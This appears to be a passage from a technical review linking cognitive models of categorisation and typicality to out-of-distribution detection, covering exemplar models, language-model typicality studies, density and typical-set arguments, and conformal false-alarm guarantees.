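Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people can classify items without a summary of the category. In their context model, a new item brings similar stored examples to mind, and people judge it from those examples alone. The model calculates the similarity of two items by assigning 1 to each matching feature and a smaller number to each mismatch, then multiplying these numbers together.

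Multiplying favours one close match over several partial ones. Suppose items have four features and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. Item A matches one stored bird on all four features and a second bird on none. Item B matches each of the two birds on two features. Both items have four matches in total, so a model that adds up matches scores them equally. The context model gives item A a total similarity of 1 + 0.0016, or about 1.0, and item B 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08. A new penguin is like item A if memory contains one penguin and one robin.

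Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments to compare the context model with models that treat each feature independently. The context model more closely matched how people learned the categories, how they classified new items and how fast they responded.

### The generalized context model

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to features that vary continuously, such as size or brightness. His generalized context model measures the distance between the new item $i$ and every stored example $j$, turns each distance into a similarity, and adds up the similarities within each category. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, a paper that Nosofsky co-wrote, use this version:

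$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_m w_m (x_{im}-x_{jm})^2}, \qquad s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

$$P(J \mid i) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in J} s_{ij}\right)^{\gamma}}{\sum_K \left(\sum_{k \in K} s_{ik}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $x_{im}$ is item $i$'s value on dimension $m$. The weight $w_m$ is how much attention people pay to that dimension, and the sensitivity $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Sanders and colleagues also allow for a small chance that people guess at random.

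The exponential connects this model to the earlier one. If distance is the sum of the differences on each dimension, the similarities on separate dimensions multiply, because $e^{-(a+b)} = e^{-a}e^{-b}$. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* notes that this gives a rule of the form Medin and Schaffer proposed.

Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, recorded which of 16 items people confused when they tried to identify them individually. He used the confusions to place the items in a space, then predicted how people would sort the same items in four tasks. The predictions were accurate, but only if he assumed that the attention weights changed from task to task. Two items can therefore be similar for one purpose and dissimilar for another, whereas a detector usually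 uses one fixed distance measure.

An exemplar model can also explain why people often classify a category's prototype easily even if they have never seen it. Nosofsky and Johansen point out that the prototype resembles many stored examples, while a training example may closely resemble only itself.

### How these models resemble detectors

A Mahalanobis detector resembles a prototype model. Battleday and colleagues use a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which weights each feature separately, in both their prototype and exemplar models. One of their prototype models uses the same weights for every category, as the usual detector does. Another gives each category its own weights, which would better suit a variable category such as pizzas.

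A nearest-neighbour detector resembles an exemplar model such as the generalized context model, but it uses only the distance to the $k$-th nearest case instead of adding up similarities to all stored cases.

If we set each logit to $\gamma \log S(y,C)$, the choice rule is the softmax function, and the energy score is minus the logarithm of its denominator. Like softmax confidence, the choice rule can therefore give "bird" a high probability for a toaster that hardly resembles any of the categories.

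### Five stored birds

The result can depend heavily on the comparison used, as a small invented example shows. Five stored birds lie on a line, with four robins at 0 and one penguin at 5, so their average is 1. A new penguin is at 5.2 and a foreign item is at 2.6.

| Score | New penguin at 5.2 | Foreign item at 2.6 | Ranked as more foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the mean | 4.2 | 1.6 | Penguin |
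| Distance to the nearest stored bird | 0.2 | 2.4 | Foreign item |
| Distance to the second-nearest stored bird | 5.2 | 2.6 | Penguin |

Distance to the mean places the new penguin farther out than the foreign item, so any threshold that accepts the penguin also accepts the foreign item. Dividing by the variance of the stored birds, as a Mahalanobis score would, shrinks both distances equally and doesn't change their order. Nearest-neighbour distance gets the order right because a stored penguin is 0.2 away from the new one. Distance to the second-nearest neighbour gets it wrong again because the new penguin's second-nearest bird is a robin.

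Adding up similarities, as the generalized context model does, works only with suitable settings. With a sensitivity of 1, the penguin's total similarity is correctly higher than the foreign item's (0.84 versus 0.39), but with a sensitivity of 0.5 it is lower (1.20 versus 1.39). The order is also wrong at a sensitivity of 1 if there are 40 robins instead of four. The penguin's total then rises to 1.04 and the foreign item's to 3.06, because forty weak resemblances to robins add up to more than one strong resemblance to a penguin.

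Using only the nearest neighbour makes the detector vulnerable to labelling errors. If the item stored at 5 were a toaster mislabelled as a bird, the detector would accept every similar toaster. Requiring a second nearby example guards against this, but then the detector needs at least two stored penguins to accept a third.

### Half a million judgments of photographs

Most laboratory experiments had used simple artificial stimuli that differed in a few obvious ways, and exemplar models had usually fitted the results better. Battleday and colleagues wanted to know whether exemplar models would also fit better for ordinary photographs. They recruited 2,570 people online to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten categories. Each person classified 20 images from each category, which produced 511,400 judgments, or about 50 per image.

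The researchers tested the models with five kinds of features for these images: raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, features from a generative network trained without labels, and features from two classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate DenseNet. The choice of features affected the results much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both kinds of model predicted people's decisions well from the classifiers' features and poorly from the other three.

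The better prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model, though they made one comparison per category and the exemplar model made 1,000. Simulations suggest that the number of dimensions explains this. With few dimensions, a prototype model's simple boundary cannot fit a complicated category, so exemplar models outperform prototype models as the number of examples grows. With many dimensions, there are more ways to separate categories with a simple boundary, and the two kinds of model performed equally well when they had many examples. The features that worked best for photographs had hundreds of dimensions.

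Battleday and colleagues raise the objection that the classifiers' features favour prototype models, because training had shaped those features so that simple boundaries would separate the classes. They reply that prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models on raw pixels and edge descriptions, which were not designed for simple boundaries. This reply is not very strong, because neither kind of model predicted people's judgments well from those features.

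For a detector, the source of the feature weights may matter more than whether a prototype or exemplar model fits better. The successful models adjusted the weight of each feature to fit human judgments, and the simplest prototype model, which could not do this, fitted less well. A Mahalanobis detector also weights its features, but according to how much the training images vary, so its weights need not resemble the ones people use.

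The experiment also leaves unclear how the models would treat a penguin. Every picture belonged to one of ten categories, and people had to choose one of those ten labels, so the data include no decisions to reject a picture as belonging to none of them. The cognitive models improved on the classifier's own probabilities mainly for pictures that people disagreed about. Some of that disagreement came from blur, because the pictures were only 32 pixels square before the researchers enlarged them. A clear photograph of a penguin would probably cause little disagreement, because "bird" is the only sensible label of the ten. A model could therefore predict these choices very well without ranking robins as more typical than penguins.

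### Similarity ratings from models that accept images

Sanders and colleagues tested a different source of features. They asked several vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, to rate how similar two rocks looked on a scale from 1 to 9. The 360 photographs made 64,620 pairs. A scaling program placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space so that pairs with high ratings lay close together. They also built spaces from human ratings and from distances between the internal features of image networks.

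The generalized context model used each space to predict how people in an earlier experiment had sorted 120 rocks into ten geological categories. The basic version had three adjustable parameters. An extended version added attention weights and five more dimensions that people had rated.

| Source of the space | Variation explained, basic version | Variation explained, extended version |
|---|---|---|
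| GPT-4o's similarity ratings | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Human similarity ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Features of a CLIP network, trained on images and captions | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| Features of ResNet-50, an image classifier | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted human sorting better than human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings were less noisy, and most pairs did have only one or two human ratings. The advantage nearly disappeared in the extended version.

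The weak result for ResNet-50 is more relevant to detectors, since many of them use features from a similar classifier. One dimension people use for rocks runs from red to green. After the researchers rotated the ResNet space to match the human one as closely as possible, the correlation on that dimension was 0.009. The extended version recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it used extra human ratings as well as new weights, so reweighting alone may not be enough. GPT-4o is also much larger than ResNet-50 and compared both pictures at once, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. It doesn't show how well GPT-4o's internal features would have done.

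A model that matches human similarity judgments well may be matching more than visual resemblance. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, had 16 people arrange 92 pictures of objects so that similar ones lay close together. The last layer of two image classifiers explained most of the variation that any model could have explained, but category labels such as "animal" explained more than any layer. All but one participant reported arranging the pictures by category. Someone who does this may put a penguin with the other birds because they know it is a bird, however odd it looks.

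Some evidence suggests that distance from a class mean corresponds to something people notice. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) measured how well people remembered individual pictures within a class. In every object class, pictures farther from the class mean in a ResNet's features tended to be easier to remember. This would be expected if the distant pictures were atypical, but odd camera angles or striking backgrounds could produce the same correlation.

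### Typicality in the word vectors of language models

Typicality ratings exist mainly for words, so the most direct comparisons use language models. These models represent words as vectors, and similar words tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compiled ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from Rosch's two studies and McCloskey and Glucksberg's, and compared them with the vectors of more than 40 models.

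They first grouped the vectors with a standard clustering program and compared the groups with the human categories, using a measure on which chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The models averaged about 0.45 with input-layer vectors and about 0.55 with vectors from each model's best layer. Both averages are far above chance, but many items were still in the wrong group.

To test typicality, they measured the angle between the vector for an item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category's name, such as "bird", then checked whether people rated the items closest to the name as the most typical. For most models the rank correlation was below 0.2, so the vectors accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the typicality ranks. BERT, an older and much smaller model that learns by filling in missing words, reached 0.38. Most models that learn by predicting the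 next word were below 0.15.

The layers that separated the categories best usually had weaker typicality correlations than the input layer. Detectors for images often take their features from a late layer because it separates the classes well. If image networks behave the same way, that layer could be a poor choice for measuring typicality, but this is a guess because Shani and colleagues tested only text.

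The measure has several weaknesses, so the low correlations may not be entirely due to the models. It compares the vector for "robin" with the vector for "bird", whereas a prototype model would compare it with the average of the vectors for different kinds of bird. The vector for "bird" reflects how people use the word, and they may use it more often about an unfamiliar species than about a robin, which they would just call a robin.

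*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) explains how a network learns to represent a distinction between categories as an axis in its internal space, and instead defines an item's typicality as its position along that axis. The most typical item is therefore the one furthest along the axis, which may not be the one nearest the average.

The human ratings also don't fully separate typicality from category membership. Rosch's scale used the same bottom value for very poor examples and for non-members, and Shani and colleagues give "bat", which is not a bird, as an example of an atypical bird. A model that placed bats far from "bird" would therefore score well on typicality for getting membership right.

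Shani and colleagues argue that the correlations are low because language models compress categories more efficiently than people do and so lose nuance. Part of their evidence is that the models' clusters scored better than human categories on a measure that favors groups with little internal spread. But the clustering program reduces the spread of the model's own vectors within each group, which gives its groups a built-in advantage over categories that people formed without seeing those vectors. The low correlations do not depend on this explanation.

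### Asking a model for ratings

Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal vectors, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Researchers can still ask a closed model for typicality ratings, as Rosch asked students. Heyman and Heyman did this with an early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* (2023). Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.58 for Dutch norms, and at 0.64 for younger and 0.60 for older English speakers. The best earlier predictions from word vectors had an average correlation of 0.37 on the Dutch data.

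The averages hide large differences between categories, so a good result in one category doesn't guarantee a good result in another. On the Dutch norms the correlation was 0.92 for musical instruments, and ChatGPT agreed with the group average better than any of the 28 human raters did. For birds it was 0.19, and ChatGPT agreed with the average less than any of them did. The bird correlations were also low in English, at 0.42 and 0.46.

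Different ways of extracting vectors from the same model can also lead to quite different conclusions about it. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA3-70B, which Shani and colleagues also tested. They gave the model a series of definitions with the matching words, then a new definition, and recorded the vector it formed just before producing the answer. When they assigned each vector to the category with the nearest average, 91% went to the right category. An exemplar method gave comparable results, much as it had for photographs.

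The same vectors predicted how people rate items on particular features, such as the speed or size of an animal. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation was 0.82. Xu and colleagues did not test typicality ratings, so their finding doesn't directly contradict Shani and colleagues. But it shows that a weak result from one kind of vector is poor evidence that a model lacks graded knowledge of a category.

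Tests that use a model's probabilities have had mixed results. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found that typicality had only a moderate influence on how models judged sentences about categories. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that models generally gave a category name a higher probability when the item was more typical. Models that fill in missing words became more uncertain as items became less typical, but models that predict the next word became less uncertain. A detector that treated uncertainty as a sign of atypicality would therefore rank items in the wrong order for models that predict the next word.

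Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied narrower categories, such as kinds of dog. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list examples for 187 categories, then tested whether models gave a higher probability to the example people thought of most readily than to the one they thought of least readily. The best model was right 73% of the time on categories for which people had listed few examples and 61% on those for which they had listed many, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the human data were unpublished, the models could not have learned the answers in training, a possibility that is harder to rule out with older published norms.

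*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name members of categories and compared their answers with published human norms. Across 14 categories, each group's most common answer made up 75% of the models' responses and 34% of people's. Models and people had the same top answer in only five categories. The procedures for models and people differed, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, someone who asked language models for examples of birds to stock a detector's memory would probably get many copies of a few common species.

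*Hey, guess what* (2026) tested the typicality of events, such as whether someone would ordinarily thank their boss, rather than of category members. It measured agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both typical and atypical events, with scores of 0.43 and 0.51. This is some evidence that a more recent closed model can still differ from people about what is normal, but it doesn't show how such a model would rate Rosch's birds or furniture.

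### Using a model's features to measure typicality

A distance in a model's features should not count as a measure of typicality until someone has checked it against human ratings for the category in question. Good average agreement across categories is not enough, as ChatGPT's ratings of birds show. Accurate classification is not enough either, since a model can sort items into the right categories and still order them badly within each one. The check also has to use the same layer, weights and distance as the detector, because changing any of them can change the result.

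Matching human typicality ratings more closely would not necessarily reduce false alarms. If distance from the average bird matched those ratings perfectly, a detector with a strict cutoff would reject penguins more consistently. Features that packed all birds tightly together would be useless for predicting typicality ratings, but they would let the detector accept penguins as easily as robins, as long as toasters stayed outside the cluster.

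## Mathematical arguments about telling rare from foreign inputs

Even if a detector had no trouble with features and used the exact probability density of the legitimate inputs, it could still reject nearly every penguin.

A small invented example shows how. Each input is a single number. Common birds make up 99% of the legitimate inputs and follow a normal distribution centred at 0. Penguins make up the other 1% and follow a normal distribution centred at 6. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so the density of legitimate inputs is

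$$p(x) = 0.99\,\phi(x) + 0.01\,\phi(x-6)$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve. A penguin at exactly 6 is as ordinary as a penguin can be, and its density is 0.0040. A common bird at 3 is an oddity, three standard deviations from the centre of its group, but its density is 0.0044. A cutoff of 0.0042 therefore rejects the ordinary penguin and accepts the odd common bird.

This cutoff rejects 99.9% of penguins and 0.26% of common birds. The overall false alarm rate is only about 1.3%, but penguins account for 80% of the false alarms.

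Lowering the cutoff to 0.001 helps in this case, because the detector then accepts about 91% of penguins and the overall false alarm rate falls to 0.14%. But if the rare 1% consisted of ten separate kinds of bird, each would have a peak density of only 0.0004, and the detector would reject all of them again. Accepting rarer kinds requires lower cutoffs, which also let in more foreign inputs. In the original example, any cutoff below 0.0006 accepts everything in the gap between the common birds and the penguins.

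### Why density is not the probability of being foreign

A density cutoff relies on the assumption that an input that is improbable among legitimate inputs is probably foreign. Li and colleagues object that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let $\pi$ be the share of all inputs that are foreign, and let $q(x)$ be the density of the foreign inputs. Then

$$P(\text{foreign} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

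Dividing this by the matching expression for legitimate inputs gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{foreign} \mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first factor is the same for every input, so the best ranking depends only on the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. A model of the legitimate inputs gives only the denominator, $p(x)$.

The top half can change the answer completely. Suppose 1% of all inputs are foreign. We can then compare the common bird at 3 with the penguin at 6 under three assumptions about where foreign inputs fall.

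| Foreign inputs | Chance that an input at 3 is foreign | Chance that an input at 6 is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 10% | 11% |
| Clustered around 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 65% | almost 0 |
| Clustered around 6, standard deviation 0.5 | almost 0 | 67% |

The cutoff of 0.0042 flags the input at 6 and accepts the one at 3 in every row. In the first row, it is wrong to flag the penguin at 6, since an input there is 89% likely to be legitimate. In the second row, it should accept the input at 6 and flag the one at 3.

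Density also depends on how engineers record the data, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose they halve all distances between values above 4.5. This loses no information, but the penguins now occupy half the space and their peak density doubles to 0.0080, so the same cutoff accepts most of them. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ stays the same because rescaling also doubles the foreign density.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a wrong model of the legitimate inputs detects foreign inputs better than the correct one. Legitimate inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0, and foreign inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although foreign inputs are far more common at 2. Its AUROC is 0.855. If the model's centre is moved far to the left, it fits the legitimate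 data very badly, but it ranks larger numbers as more foreign, which is the order that the Bayes ratio gives. Its AUROC is then 0.921, the highest possible. They also report that degrading a density model of a classifier's features improved its detection.

A detector based on the ratio needs some assumption about $q$. In outlier exposure, which trains the detector on sample outliers, the choice of samples serves as that assumption and determines how the detector treats rare inputs. The dermatology study used rare skin conditions as sample outliers, which corresponds to the third row of the table.

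### When legitimate and foreign inputs overlap

No detector can exceed the 0.921 in the last example, even if it uses the exact densities of both groups, because some legitimate and foreign inputs have the same value. An input with a value of 1, for example, could have come from either group. A threshold at 1 misses 16% of foreign inputs and raises false alarms on 16% of legitimate ones.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves the general result that every detector has a nonzero chance of error if foreign inputs sometimes fall where legitimate inputs can also occur. More training data improves the estimates of the two groups' densities but doesn't reduce their overlap. Only a different measurement, such as a second photograph from another angle, can do that.

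It is much less clear whether the foreign pictures in the usual benchmarks overlap with the legitimate ones. Zhang and colleagues think they don't, because they would not expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10's population of animals and vehicles, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero. A detector with the true density could then accept all penguins and reject all house numbers by accepting every input whose density is above zero. On this view, rare inputs are no obstacle in principle, and the only difficulty is estimating the density. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no one can test the assumption of no overlap.

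However, a tiny estimation error can reverse the ranking. In one example, there are a million equally likely legitimate images and 10,000 foreign ones. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the foreign images, spread evenly, each foreign image has a probability of 0.00000100 and each legitimate one 0.00000099. The model therefore ranks every foreign image as more probable than every legitimate one. Yet its average negative log-likelihood on legitimate images, the usual measure of fit, rises only from about 13.82 to 13.83.

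The same insensitivity affects rare groups. If a model of the bird mixture underestimated the penguins' density a hundredfold, its average negative log-likelihood would rise by only about 0.04. A developer who checked the average fit could easily miss the error.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no single test works against every possible kind of foreign input. For example, suppose legitimate points form a round, bell-shaped cloud around the origin of a plane, and each foreign point is a legitimate point moved onto a diagonal line at the same distance from the origin. The two sets look completely different, but density in a round cloud depends only on distance from the origin. The densities therefore have the same distribution in both sets, and a density detector can only guess. For any other score of this kind, someone can construct foreign inputs that defeat it in the same way. Any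 claim that a detector works therefore has to specify which foreign inputs it is meant to detect.

### Typical sets

For images, the density can be highest at a point where samples almost never fall. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where all of them are zero. A random sample's distance from that point, its norm, is the square root of the sum of 3,072 squares. Each square averages 1, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, and nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between 53 and 58 from the centre. The density at the centre is about $e^{1536}$ times as high as on the shell, but the shell has so much more volume that almost no samples fall near the centre.

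Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution centred on a plain grey image. The grey image is the most probable one, but no sample looks like it.

Information theory calls the region where samples do fall the typical set. Its definition uses the entropy $H$, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples. For a single input, membership of the typical set means that

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

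for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. An input can fail by being too improbable or too probable. This is nearly the reverse of typicality in psychology. The plain grey image is the perfect prototype of its distribution, and it is far outside the typical set.

Rarity is also harder to detect from the density in high dimensions. In the one-dimensional mixture, penguins stand out because their rarity raises $-\log p$ by $\ln 99$, or 4.6, while the standard deviation of $-\log p$ among common birds is only 0.7. In 3,072 dimensions, rarity still adds 4.6, but the standard deviation among ordinary samples is 39, so a group that was rare but otherwise as varied as the common one would hardly stand out.

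This holds only if the model represents the rare group as a group. A Mahalanobis detector with one average for all birds doesn't represent penguins separately, so they remain far out in the tail. Real rare groups may also differ in how varied they are. Penguins photographed against plain snow could have an unusually high density because the images are easy to predict pixel by pixel.

### The typicality test

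Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test for whether a batch of inputs comes from the training population:

1. Train a generative model, and average $-\log p$ over the training data to estimate the entropy.
2. Average $-\log p$ over the new batch, and take the absolute difference from the estimate.
3. Draw many batches of the same size from legitimate data held back from training, and compute the same difference for each.
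4. Flag the new batch if its difference exceeds 99% of those.

With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, but only 1% of legitimate batches. This was a large improvement on a one-sided density cutoff, which accepts the house numbers because of their high density.

The test failed in other cases. A different model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave letters of the alphabet almost the same distribution of densities as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. With a model trained on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR images matched those of the faces so closely that no threshold could have separated them.

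The test is much weaker when a monitor has to judge one input at a time, as it usually does. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry explain in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* that single legitimate inputs vary so much that a large difference may not indicate a foreign input. Averaging over 25 inputs cuts the random variation to a fifth, but each input then contributes only a twenty-fifth of the average. A batch test therefore can't identify a single foreign input, such as a toaster, or confirm that a single rare input, such as a penguin, is legitimate.

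Keshtmand and colleagues instead group each test input with its nearest neighbours among the other test inputs, and score the group. With CIFAR-100 as the legitimate data and house numbers as the foreign data, this gave an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.828 for nearest-neighbour distance. The method seems less promising for rare inputs, because if the test inputs include only one penguin, it will be grouped with other kinds of bird.

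### The right norm with the wrong shape

Some generative models, called normalising flows, turn each image reversibly into a list of numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A simple typicality test checks whether the list's norm is close to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, give a counterexample with five entries:

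$$z = (\sqrt{5},\, 0,\, 0,\, 0,\, 0)$$

A vector with one entry of $\sqrt{5}$ and four zeros has a norm of exactly $\sqrt{5}$, so it passes the norm test. Osada and colleagues describe the large entry as extremely improbable. That is an exaggeration for five entries, since a standard normal draw is at least that far from zero about 2.5% of the time. The description is accurate for 3,072 entries, because the single nonzero entry would have to be 55.4.

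Osada and colleagues found the same kind of failure in real data, using adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. When they split each list into two parts, both parts had unusual norms, but the deviations cancelled out. For one type of attack on CIFAR-10, the norm test had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests whether the entries in the list, taken together, follow a bell curve and whether neighbouring entries are correlated. The method flags an input if either result is extreme. With CIFAR-10 as the legitimate data, its AUROC against house numbers was 0.946, compared with 0.790 for the single-input typicality test and 0.105 for plain density. Against celebrity faces, its AUROC was only 0.671, but the typicality test scored 0.421, which is worse than guessing.

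The typicality test wrongly flagged legitimate CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, giving them its highest scores because their density was unusually high. The new method mostly avoided this bias, but it still flagged some legitimate images with large plain patches. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this to the flow model, which failed to turn such patches into proper noise. Both methods could therefore wrongly flag a penguin on snow, mainly because of the plain background rather than the penguin's rarity.

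A deeper objection is that nothing makes the typical set the right region to accept. Zhang and colleagues imagine a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable series is all heads, but it is outside the typical set, which contains series with about 75% heads. If the all-heads series replaces one particular series with 75% heads, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable. It is better by those two standards, yet a detector that accepts only this set would reject an ordinary series as foreign. The counterexample from Osada and colleagues is similar. The vector with one large entry has the same density as every other vector of that norm, and it looks suspicious only because people have picked out "one large entry" as a pattern that matters.

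Zhang and colleagues conclude that typicality tests succeed because they correct a model's errors. If a model mistakenly gives some foreign images too much density, a test that flags unusually high density will catch them. But the test will also wrongly flag legitimate images whose density really is high.

### Kinds seen only once

The examples so far have assumed that the density is known or that a model has learned it from plenty of data. But the rarest kinds of input may have only one training example each. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, analyses what a classifier should do with such an example.

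Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of birds photographed from different angles. The subpopulation frequencies have a long tail, so a training set of $n$ examples will include some subpopulations exactly once. From that one example, a learner cannot tell whether the subpopulation has a frequency of around $1/n$ or is far rarer. In the first case, another example is likely to appear among the next $n$ inputs, so the subpopulation is worth learning. In the second, the example is an outlier, and its subpopulation will probably never recur.

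For example, suppose there are 100 kinds with a frequency of $1/n$ and 10,000 kinds with a hundredth of that frequency. In a large training set of $n$ examples, about 37 of the more common kinds and 99 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once. A kind that appears once therefore has a 27% chance of being one of the more common ones. A classifier that ignores every kind that appears once loses accuracy on those 37 and gains almost nothing from ignoring the other 99, since they rarely come up again.

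Feldman's theorem puts a price on this:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of once-seen examples not fitted})$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance of seeing it exactly once is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. In the invented example it is about $0.28/n$.

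Feldman computes a more realistic case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of examples appear only once, and each of these that the classifier fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its error rate. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

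Fitting these examples often requires memorising their labels. Feldman measures memorisation as how much more likely a classifier is to get a training example right when it is trained with that example than when it is trained without it. If the difference is large, the classifier could not have worked out the label from the rest of the data.

Mislabelled examples complicate the argument. If a mislabelled robin has hundreds of correctly labelled robins around it, a classifier can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one does harm. If an example is the only one of its kind, there are no similar examples from which to infer its label. Memorising the given label is still the best policy as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. The classifier will therefore learn some false labels, because it cannot memorise the true labels of such examples without also memorising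 the false ones.

Limiting memorisation, for example to protect privacy, may therefore reduce accuracy. Feldman cites a study in which private training reduced accuracy on house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, and argues that such losses can be greater for less frequent subgroups.

The theorem is about choosing labels and doesn't carry over directly to detection. A classifier loses little by memorising a useless example, because similar inputs rarely recur. A detector that accepts everything near a single training example risks accepting foreign inputs, and whether that risk is worth taking again depends on $q(x)$. Both still face the same uncertainty about the single example. Nearest-neighbour detectors with a large $k$ can reject kinds of input that have few training examples, and Feldman's argument suggests that in a long-tailed population those kinds can together make up a substantial share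 of the inputs.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Several methods from 2026 offer proven limits on false alarms. Most use conformal prediction, which compares a new input's score with the scores of legitimate examples held back for calibration. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use this formula for a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$ and $n$ calibration scores $s_i$:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

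The result, called a p-value, is roughly the share of legitimate examples that look at least as suspicious as the new one. The detector flags the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate that the developer will tolerate. If a new legitimate input comes from the same population as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes, this guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model, so it holds even for a useless score.

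The guarantee applies only to the average false alarm rate over all legitimate inputs. If a group makes up a share $w$ of them, its false alarm rate can be as high as $\alpha/w$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, this sets no limit for any group that makes up 5% of inputs or less. In the bird mixture, setting $\alpha$ to 1.3% gives a cutoff close to 0.0042, and the detector rejects practically every penguin even though the guarantee holds.

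Bista and colleagues tested the method on email, with 2,000 legitimate messages for calibration and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. They list the detection rate and fairness to subgroups among the things the method does not guarantee.

Problems with calibration data could also affect unusual cases more than others. Developers often take their confirmed legitimate examples from messages that the earlier system cleared or that analysts happened to review. If that system tended to flag odd messages and nobody reviewed them, the calibration set will contain too few odd but legitimate messages.

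A change in the population weakens the guarantee further. If the distribution of legitimate inputs shifts by $\varepsilon$ (in total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event), the limit becomes $\alpha + \varepsilon$. For example, if the share of penguins in the mixture rises from 1% to 5% and no foreign inputs arrive, the shift is about 0.04 and the false alarm rate rises from about 1.3% to 5.2%, almost exactly the new limit.

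*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses a different quantity, the share of flagged inputs that are legitimate. Existing methods mainly control the expected value of this share, whereas the new bounds apply to the share itself. An operator can use them to bound how many of today's flags may be wrong, but not to bound separately how many of those wrong flags fall on atypical inputs.

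Bomatter and colleagues also prove a limit for their noise test, and theirs is also an average over legitimate inputs. They describe the control as strict, but the proven limit is loose for calibration sets of ordinary size. With $n$ calibration examples, it holds with probability $1-\delta$ and equals

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{4}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

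With 5,000 examples, the size of the paper's CIFAR-10 validation set, a target of 5% gives a proven limit of nearly 20% at 95% confidence. The measured rates were close to the targets, so the method seems to work much better than the proof guarantees.

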